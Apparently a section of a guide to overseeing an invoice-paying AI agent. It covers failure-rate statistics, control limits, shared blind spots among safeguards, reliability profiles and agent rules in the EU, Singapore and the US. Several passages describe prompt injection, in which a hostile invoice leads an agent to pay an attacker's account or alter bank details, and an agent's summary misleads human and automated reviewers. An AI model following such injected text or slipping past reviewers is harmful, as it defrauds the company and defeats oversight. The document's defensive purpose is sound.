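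Judging whether tests are representative is difficult. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient, and that developers decide project by project. In the open-source agent projects they cite, only about 7% to 8% of tests cover properties such as security, performance and resilience.

### Why the bound doesn't cover attackers

A failure rate measured on ordinary cases does not predict how often an agent will fail under attack, because an attacker chooses the cases. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account only when an invoice contains one unusual sentence. Three thousand ordinary invoices will almost certainly not include it, so the record will show no wrong payments. A fraudster who finds the sentence can put it in every invoice they send.

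Adding 3,000 known attacks to the test doesn't solve this, because an adaptive attacker can write a new one. The company can get better evidence by assuming the model obeys the attacker. A tester replaces the model with a short script that requests a payment to account 7718, a change to a supplier's bank details and an email of raw invoice rows to the auditor. If the harness blocks all three, that protection doesn't depend on the model resisting instructions hidden in an invoice.

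The rules will allow some harmful requests, such as a payment slightly above the correct amount. A daily limit caps the total loss per day. If the agent may pay at most €500 at a time and €10,000 a day without a clerk's approval, the finance director can decide whether the company could bear losing €10,000 a day until someone noticed.

### How the four steps depend on one another

When a clerk approves 3,000 of an agent's payments and refuses none, this shows only that the clerk noticed no errors. The upper bound on the agent's failure rate after n such approvals is 3/n if the clerk catches every error, but rises to 3/(c × n) if the clerk catches only a share c of them. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that catch rate, 3,000 approvals provide about as much evidence as 408 properly checked payments, and the agent's failure rate could be as high as 0.7%,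 rather than 0.1%.

Planted errors can measure the catch rate, but with the same statistical uncertainty. A clerk who catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run.

Reducing supervision can also make an agent look better than it is. If a clerk stops checking small payments, the company will find fewer errors among them, and the finance director may see this as a reason to raise the limit. To prevent this, the company should keep checking a random sample at every stage. If a clerk thoroughly checks 50 small payments a day and finds no errors, it takes 60 working days to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%.

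The failure counts come from the audit trail, so gaps in the trail distort them. If the harness crashes before it saves a failed run, that run is missing from the count. The accounts department can check for gaps by comparing the number of payments in the log with the number on the bank statement, and the number of invoices received with the number the agent finished.

A fixed workflow makes past runs more informative, because each invoice goes through the same steps. An agent that chooses its own route may take a new one on its 3,001st invoice. Even in a fixed workflow, runs through rarely used branches need to be counted separately, because 3,000 exact matches are no evidence of how the workflow handles damage claims.

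Prompt injection can mislead the people and software that are supposed to catch it. If the approval screen shows a summary that the agent wrote after reading a hostile invoice, the clerk may see "bank details confirmed by supplier" and approve. An automated reviewer that reads the same summary may do the same. The company might then count both approvals as evidence that the agent is reliable.

For this reason, a company can't simply multiply the failure rates of its safeguards. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and a clerk misses 20%. Multiplying gives 2%, but the correct calculation is:

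share missed by both = share the reviewer misses × share of those that the clerk also misses

The bad payments that get past the reviewer are likely to be the convincing ones. If the clerk misses 80% of those, 8% of all bad payments get through, four times the 2% found by multiplying the two separate miss rates. The company can conclude from those two rates only that the combined figure is between zero and 10%.

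Safeguards tend to miss the same incorrect payments when they share a source of information, such as a supplier database that contains a false account number. Their misses may also overlap because they rely on the same model, or because the clerk checks a request less carefully after an automated reviewer has checked it. The company can measure the overlap by giving the clerk requests with planted errors that the automated reviewer has passed and counting how many the clerk catches. A safeguard with its own source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier's known number, should overlap less.

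Hsu and colleagues point out that when a company builds its agents on one platform, a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template affects all of them, and assessing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the shared problem. Ten agents that each have a 1% chance of failure could therefore all fail on the same day.

### What a permission should cover and when it should lapse

In a working draft circulated in September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent in a financial institution a "reliability profile". Hsu is a former acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit. A profile describes a particular installation of the agent, including its model, harness, tools, credentials and responsible owner. A vendor's test results can support a profile but can't replace one, because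 the same product may have read-only access at one bank and permission to move money at another.

Each profile states how independently and in what setting the agent works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Actions are ranked in twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data ranks lowest, moving funds ninth, and creating or empowering other agents highest. On this scale alone, an agent that reads data with no supervision poses less risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

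A profile for the invoice agent might allow it to pay exact matches under €500 to existing suppliers after a clerk approves them. The profile would prohibit the agent from changing bank details or emailing anyone outside the company, and would list the account check, the payment keys and the log as controls. If the company later wanted the agent to pay damage claims, it would need separate evidence for those.

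A profile also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average is. In the draft's example of an agent that investigates financial-crime alerts, one floor is that it never invents a fact in a case report. The accounts department could set a floor of no payments to unverified accounts and a looser limit for ordinary mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% makes three errors in 3,000 payments on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven ordinary errors in 3,000 payments would therefore be a sensible trigger for moving the agent back a stage, but a single payment to an unverified account should be enough to move it back.

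The draft's two worked examples are valid for one month, or until a material change if that comes first. A profile would normally become void if the agent gets a new model or harness, takes on a more consequential type of action, moves to a new setting or loses an important control. New data can also void it. If the company buys a Polish business and starts receiving invoices in złoty, the agent's record with euro invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

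Frequent expiry makes strong evidence hard to collect. At 20 damage claims a day, the agent handles about 420 in 21 working days, so even after a month with no failures, its true failure rate could still be 0.7%. When only the model changes, the company could run the new version on several thousand saved invoices overnight, then alongside the old version for a few days. The company would have to keep those invoices longer than the 90 days suggested earlier for full email text, or remove the personal data from them.

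The draft has three levels of assurance. At the first, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, an independent assessor runs those tests. The overall level is that of the lowest-rated part of the profile, so an agent whose credentials have been thoroughly tested can't rise above the first level if nobody has tested its human approvals.

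In one of the draft's examples, a bank's payments agent may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but not move funds. The bank has tested these limits itself. When the vendor releases a new model version, the profile is suspended until the bank tests the agent again.

Hsu and colleagues haven't yet tested the scheme in practice. They ask whether two reviewers would classify the same agent the same way, how many times a test should be repeated, and whether planted errors predict how people respond to real ones. They also acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. A company can already use the parts that need no outside agreement, such as a list of prohibited actions and an expiry date.

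### How much freedom deployed agents have

The most detailed public data on this come from a vendor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 to early 2026, covering Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

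These figures fit the earlier suggestion that experienced users change how they supervise, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The increase continued smoothly between model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

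The customers' tool calls cover a wider range of work:

| Measure | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |
| A person involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person involved, complex tasks | 67% |

A Claude model made these classifications from the text of each call, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The figures for involvement are therefore upper bounds, but a company may also have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

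The 0.8% figure is also a poor estimate for agents that make payments, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and finance for no more than a few percent. If an invoice agent makes ten calls per invoice and the last one sends money, 10% of its calls are hard to reverse.

Anthropic collected these data before automated review replaced manual approval as Claude Code's default. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, and would email enterprise administrators before changing their default. A vendor's update can therefore reduce an agent's supervision, so a company should set its approval settings explicitly and check them after each update.

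Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, and suggests they ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

### Laws and official guidance in December 2026

The EU AI Act also does not require approval for every action. Its main rules on oversight and records apply to "high-risk" systems. The duties below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* and *Article 19* pages and the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages.

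| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log relevant events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Let people monitor, override and stop the system, with oversight that matches its risks and autonomy |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Assign competent overseers, monitor use, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

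None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among the uses covered from 2027. Paying suppliers isn't one of these, so the duties probably won't apply to the invoice agent. They would probably apply if the company used the same agent to screen job applicants.

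A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Agents change often, so whether they stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

A company could meet the logging rules and still be unable to settle the furniture dispute. Article 12 requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, so logs for other systems could omit the approver. Logs kept for six months would cover a March payment disputed in June, but not one disputed a year later.

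Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause this bias. The experiments on approval support that criticism. A provider can warn a clerk about automation bias, but the clerk's employer decides how many requests the clerk has to review each day.

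Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 in May and was updated again in June. Besides the triggers for human approval described earlier, it advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that the January version recommends testing whole workflows before use, then limiting the initial release to some users or features. The May version added case studies on automation bias and on agents supplied by other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

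Hsu and colleagues describe a more technical model that Singapore's financial regulator published in July. In this model, software checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk limits before each action, and keeps a tamper-evident log.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists the initiative's subjects as security, identity and agents' ability to work with other systems. A related NIST project on agents' identities and permissions took public comments until 2 April and may lead to a demonstration. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such work isn't binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing requirements.

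NIST also asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. They considered continuous monitoring essential but immature.

In April, the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore have to rely on their general risk-management practices for these systems. According to Hsu and colleagues, there is no published standard yet for describing an agent's permissions, autonomy and controls in a form that someone else can test.
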